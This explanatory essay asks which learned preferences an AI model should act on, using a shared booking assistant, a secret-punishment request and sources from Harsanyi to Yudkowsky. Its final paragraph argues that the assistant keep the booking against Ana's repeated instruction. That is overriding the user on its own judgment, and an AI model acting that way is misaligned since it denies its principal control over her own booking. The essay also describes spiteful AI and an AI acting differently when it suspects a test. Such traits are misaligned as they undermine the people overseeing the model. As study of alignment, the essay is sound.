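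## Which learned preferences should an AI act on?

Ana and Ben run a weekend market stall and share an AI assistant that handles their bookings. Ben secretly keeps 200 dollars of the takings. When Ana finds out, he pays the money back, but she is still angry. Ben is about to move abroad, and they have one fair left, where he would earn 150 dollars and she would earn 50. Ana asks the assistant to cancel the booking and let Ben think the organisers did it. She would give up 50 dollars to deprive him of 150, and he would learn nothing from it.

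An assistant that has learned about punishment from people could understand Ana's wish to punish Ben without approving of it. It would expect her to be angry and might suggest that Ben apologise, but it wouldn't treat her wish as a reason to cancel the booking. Another assistant might count the wish among the things Ana wants and weigh it against the harm cancelling would do to her and Ben. An assistant could also itself want to punish people. It might then cancel the booking even after Ana had forgiven Ben, or make trouble for a user who had lied to it.

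### Leaving hostile preferences out of the sum

The economist John Harsanyi defined social utility as the average of everyone's utility, but argued in 1977 that some preferences should not count towards it. He first replaced people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He then excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarians care about other people out of goodwill, as members of one moral community, and the hostile part of someone's personality has no claim to be considered in that community.

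Suppose Ana would give up as much as 80 dollars to see Ben lose his 150, and that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Cancelling costs Ana 50 dollars, so it is worth 80 − 50 = 30 dollars to her. It costs Ben 150, so an assistant that counted both would refuse. But if five of Ana's friends are as angry as she is, the total becomes 6 × 80 − 50 − 150 = 280 dollars, and the assistant should cancel. A large enough crowd could justify almost any punishment this way, even of someone innocent. If the assistant ignores everyone's wish to see Ben lose money, the total is −200 dollars however many people are angry.

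The scope of Harsanyi's exclusion is less clear. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, which is a response to someone breaking a social norm. Ana is responding to a theft, but Harsanyi's list of excluded preferences includes resentment. An AI that ignored every wish to make someone worse off would also ignore the wish to fine a free rider. If it ignored only wishes with a bad motive, it would have to know the motive, and refusing a low offer doesn't reveal it, because Yamagishi's spiteful and altruistic punishers both did so.

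Excluding preferences also conflicts with Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. Heath (1988) objects that putting the theory into practice would probably violate one of its own basic principles and threaten personal liberty. Someone would have to decide which of Ana's wishes were too hostile to count, and a widely used AI would make that decision for millions of people.

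*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* counts people's happiness instead of their preferences, which avoids having to judge their motives. It argues that concern for others, whether kind or malicious, should count only insofar as it affects one's own happiness, because otherwise some people's welfare would count several times. Ana's wish would then matter only to the extent that cancelling made her happier, and it might not matter at all, since Carlsmith's punishers felt worse for punishing. But this rule would also disregard an onlooker's wish that a cheated stranger get her money back, apart from any happiness it brought the onlooker, though the stranger's own loss would still count.

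### Greene's argument against retribution

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, thinks that people punish out of anger and then invent theories about what wrongdoers deserve. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), he cites a study by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov that gave participants two versions of a case in which a child had died after taking a flu vaccine. In one, fining the manufacturer would lead it to produce a safer vaccine. In the other, the fine would lead the company to stop making the vaccine, although the vaccine did more good than harm and no other company could make it. Most participants thought the fine should be the same in both versions.

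In another study that Greene cites, people rated how outrageous various acts were and chose punishments for them, and the average ratings and punishments correlated almost perfectly (0.98). In a third, researchers told people to punish in order to deter crime, which would mean heavier penalties for crimes that are hard to detect. Participants instead made all the penalties somewhat heavier. These studies show that people often want to punish when it will do no good. Greene concludes that thinking about consequences plays a negligible role when people ordinarily judge what punishment is right, but that goes too far, since even young children punish more when the culprit can learn from it.

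Greene explains this by evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a direct desire to punish, so they didn't have to work out when punishing would secure the benefits of future cooperation. Similarly, people want food because it is pleasant, not because they have worked out that they need it. The desire to punish helped to stabilise cooperation, but people also feel it where punishing achieves nothing, as in Ana's case. If wrongdoers deserved to suffer regardless of the consequences, it would be a remarkable coincidence that evolution had given us feelings to match. Greene calls our taste for justice "a useful illusion" in *Moral tribes*.

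This argument is aimed at philosophers who think reason can discover a moral truth about what people deserve. An assistant can give weight to Ana's wish without believing in such a truth, just as it can book her favourite restaurant without believing its food is objectively the best. Greene himself says a tendency isn't wrong just because it is a by-product of evolution, and gives the love of adopted children as an example.

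But Ana's wish would harm Ben, and she would probably justify the harm by saying he deserved it. If that is her reason and Greene's argument convinces her, she no longer has grounds for the wish. If she wants Ben to lose money whether or not he deserves it, the argument doesn't apply, and the assistant would need a reason like Harsanyi's to disregard her wish.

### An AI that reads the argument

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, study how arguments like Greene's would affect an AI that had learned human values. They illustrate such arguments with a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that someone gave her a pill to make her believe it. She no longer has a reason to hold the belief, though she shouldn't conclude that it is false. Similarly, people who learn that evolution gave them a value for reasons unrelated to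 moral truth may lose their justification for it.

Dale and Saad suggest that such arguments could help filter the values an AI acts on. This applies even if the AI only aims to do what people want, because people may want it to consider where their values came from. But the filter could remove too much. Beliefs about fairness may also have evolved because they helped people cooperate, and concern for others' suffering presumably evolved too. An argument that removed retribution could then also remove fairness and much of the concern for consequences that would replace retribution.

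An AI might also find these arguments by itself. Even if it had learned Ana's values perfectly from her choices, it could read Greene's work online and change its mind about which of those values to act on. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep the arguments from a capable AI for long. Training it to accept only the good arguments could also go wrong. For example, an AI that had learned to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might stop caring about friends and family, since that care has tribal origins too.

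Dale and Saad recommend that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because the wrong response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while the right response wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They propose a parliament of AIs with different philosophical outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. If Ana's request went to such a parliament, a utilitarian member would see no benefit in cancelling, and the booking would stand. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the proposal is much less appealing when doing nothing is also risky, as in driving on a motorway. It could also fail to protect a norm that depends on somebody punishing those who break it.

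### An AI that wants revenge

An AI that valued punishment for its own sake would be more dangerous than one that only helped people punish. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, 2023) call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences. Their definition includes vengefulness, so it covers the retributive motive in Crockett's secret punishment experiment.

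An AI could become spiteful in several ways. If it learns by imitating people who retaliate when they gain nothing by it, wanting to retaliate may be an effective way to match their behaviour. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, harming a rival can help an agent as much as improving its own performance. A spiteful agent may also win concessions because others expect it to accept heavy losses in a fight.

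Training can also fail to correct a motive that is too harsh. Suppose several AIs cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by never cooperating again. If nobody betrays anyone during training, no AI carries out the threat, so training doesn't reveal how destructive that would be.

An illustrative calculation shows how spite makes conflict more likely. Two AIs must divide 10 units of some resource. If they fight, they destroy 4 units and each can expect to get 3. An AI that cares only about its own share will accept any share of at least 3. Now suppose that every unit the other AI gets feels to it like losing s units of its own. A share of x is then worth x − s(10 − x), and fighting is worth 3 − 3s, so it accepts only if

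x ≥ (3 + 7s) / (1 + s).

With s at 0.5, the AI insists on at least 4.33 units. Two AIs without spite could agree on any split that gave each at least 3 units, but two with this much spite have much less room to agree. If s is above 1 for both, each demands more than half, so they will fight.

If only one agent is spiteful, the other has to offer it at least 4.33 units instead of 3. Removing an AI's spite could therefore leave it and the people it serves with worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have committed to a strategy.

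They still want AIs to punish sometimes, but to deter bad behaviour rather than to make the offender suffer. Secret punishment would be a good test of which motive an AI has. An AI that punished only to deter should stop paying to punish when neither the culprit nor anyone else will find out, unless it realises that the researchers are testing it.

Byrnes has argued in an online discussion that a useful AI needs neither a drive for revenge nor a drive for fairness. He wrote that an AI could invent a better solar cell without these drives, which suit life in small, highly social groups of hunter-gatherers. The person he was debating agreed that an AI could do without the anger behind revenge, but wanted designers to include something like empathy. An assistant that divides money between Ana and Ben needs to know what people consider fair, though an AI that invents solar cells may not. The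 assistant can know this without resenting anyone, so Byrnes's point is a good reason not to build the drives into an AI, but it doesn't show that an AI should ignore them in people.

### Resentment as a way of taking people seriously

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson defended resentment, one of the feelings that Harsanyi later wanted to exclude. Resentment responds to the attitude behind an act. If someone treads on a person's hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives her reason to resent him. Many responders in ultimatum games likewise seem to react to the proposer's intention as well as to the money.

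People usually set aside resentment towards small children and people with severe mental illness, and see them as needing management, treatment or training. Strawson doubted that we could see everyone this way for long, and thought that human relationships would be much poorer if we did. An assistant that treated Ana's anger only as a symptom to soothe would ignore her complaint. If it treated Ben's theft only as behaviour to correct, it would fail to treat him as a responsible adult.

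Strawson thought that being prepared to see an offender suffer was part of these attitudes, so his account gives some support to punishment. It gives much less to Ana's secret plan, because Ben can't answer for what he did if he thinks the organisers cancelled the booking. The assistant would take both of them more seriously if it helped Ana tell Ben how angry she was and gave him the chance to apologise.

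Retributivists go further than Strawson and hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it does any good. Kant wrote that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they should first execute the last murderer in prison. This sounds harsh, but the idea of desert also protects people from punishment they don't deserve. An assistant that cared about desert would not punish an innocent stallholder whom everyone believed was guilty, or ruin someone over 5 dollars to frighten others, whereas one that cared only about deterrence might.

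Bennett's *Retributivism* discusses more recent theories that justify punishment as a way to denounce wrongdoing and express moral emotions. Strobel's students may have punished for this reason. But a secret punishment would express nothing to Ben. Only a theory that treats his suffering as good in itself would give the assistant a reason to cancel.

Critics of such theories offer explanations much like Greene's. IAI's *Morality is motivated by getting revenge* traces the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer to an urge to strike back, which feels so natural that people rarely question it. *Are We Obligated to Our Instincts?* adds that evolution may have given us one way to restrain cheats, but we are free to find better ones. An AI can accept these criticisms and still use desert as a limit on punishment. It would never help punish anyone more than they deserved, but it wouldn't treat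 the fact that someone deserves to suffer as a reason to punish them.

### What happens if nobody wants to punish

People who gain nothing from punishing may still benefit others by doing it. In the public goods game with four players and 10 dollars each, a lone free rider gains 5 dollars by not contributing. If another player pays 2 dollars to take 6 from him, he ends up 1 dollar worse off than if he had contributed. But the punisher is 2 dollars poorer, and each of the three contributors would rather leave the expense to the other two. If all three do this, nobody punishes, and contributions fall as they did when Fehr and Gächter's players could not punish.

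People who want to punish for its own sake solve this problem because they don't need anything in return. Greene partly accepts this. According to the John Howard Society of Canada's *The desire to punish*, he thinks some intuitive sense of justice is necessary for cooperation. An AI that refused to act on its users' wish to punish, or talked them out of it, could weaken norms of fairness that users who are less inclined to punish also depend on.

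However, a group can enforce its norms without anyone wanting revenge. The four players could agree beforehand to pay 50 cents each into a fund and have an AI use the 2 dollars to fine any free rider. This meets the need for enforcement without giving weight to every angry person's wishes. But it requires an agreement that people will respect, and without one, their willingness to punish may be all that protects the norm. The need for enforcement gives little support to Ana's plan in any case, because neither Ben nor anyone else who might think of stealing will know that she has punished him.

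### Learning each community's norms

Communities also disagree about whom it is right to punish. Dale and Saad point out that the values an AI should follow may depend on whom it affects. An assistant that affects only its user might follow her preferences, but a system that could shape the future of humanity shouldn't depend on any one person's preferences. A request for antisocial punishment is a good test of the possible answers. Suppose a player in a public goods game asks an AI to spend her money on punishing the most generous member of her group.

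An AI could follow the norms of the community it is working in. It would understand why a Gnau villager refuses a large gift, and wouldn't apply Boston's norms everywhere. But if it learned local norms from what people do, it might agree to punish generous players in cities where such punishment is common. The generous players belong to the community too, and may see the punishment as abuse.

Defenders of this answer can reply that what people do often differs from what they think is right. Much antisocial punishment is probably revenge, and people can take revenge without thinking their community approves. An AI could ask people, including those who are punished, how appropriate a punishment is, as Krupka and Weber did for choices in the dictator game. This answers the objection in communities where most people disapprove of antisocial punishment. But an AI that followed local norms would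 still have to help punish a member for giving more than the others if most people thought she deserved a fine.

### Acting only on what people share

In December 2025 Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, proposed that researchers define human values by the moral intuitions and other preferences that humans evolved to have and that nearly everyone shares. These intuitions clearly favour fairness and oppose killing everyone, but they leave open many questions on which societies disagree, such as how to balance individual freedom against social cohesion. Dearnaley would have AIs study evolutionary psychology to find out what the shared values are.

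Acting only on shared preferences seems to do well on the test. Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, but they differed widely in how much they punished generous players. An AI following this rule might therefore agree to fine a free rider but refuse to fine a generous player.

A norm can be widely shared without having evolved, since people everywhere could have learned it from similar experiences. The urge to retaliate is probably older than our species, but third-party punishment may not be. So Dearnaley's definition might include the urge to retaliate, which leads to much antisocial punishment, and leave out the norm against free riding.

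He also allows for evolved values that depend on circumstances. For example, people may have evolved to care more about cohesion if they grow up in a society that seems to be in danger. By the same reasoning, people might have evolved to treat a fine from a neighbour as an attack if they live where courts are unreliable. Antisocial punishment would then be one of those people's values.

A critic of the proposal objected that evolution also gave humans tribalism and a desire for dominance, so an AI with human values would not be safe. Dearnaley replied that the ability to reconsider values that no longer serve us is itself an evolved human trait, and that people who live with the risk of extinction have good reason to treat the whole species as their tribe. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on what people would conclude after thinking about their evolved intuitions, not just on the intuitions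 themselves.

### Asking what people would want on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, made reflection the basis of his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted a very powerful AI to do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

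Of the three answers, this one deals best with antisocial punishment. An AI that followed it would consider what the player would want if she knew that the generous member had not punished her and that fining him would probably lead him to contribute less. If she wanted revenge, she would see that she had picked the wrong person and would probably change her mind. If she believed that everyone should contribute the same amount, she might still want to fine him, but he would presumably still disagree, so the AI would not act on her wish.

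Nobody can observe what a person would want after ideal reflection, so an AI would have to predict it, and could attribute its own opinions to her without either of them noticing. The result might also depend on which arguments she heard first. Dearnaley doubts that reflection would lead to a single answer. Debunking arguments add to this problem because experts disagree about how far people should revise their values in response.

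An everyday assistant doesn't have to extrapolate so far. It can give its user the relevant facts, wait until she is less angry and ask again. The assistant still influences her by choosing which facts to mention, but she can question them or ask for others, and the answer is her own. It could remind Ana that Ben would never know why he had lost the money, and warn her that punishing him might make her feel worse. She might then decide to confront him instead. If she still wanted to cancel, the assistant should keep the booking and tell her that it has, because Ben would presumably want to trade at the fair.
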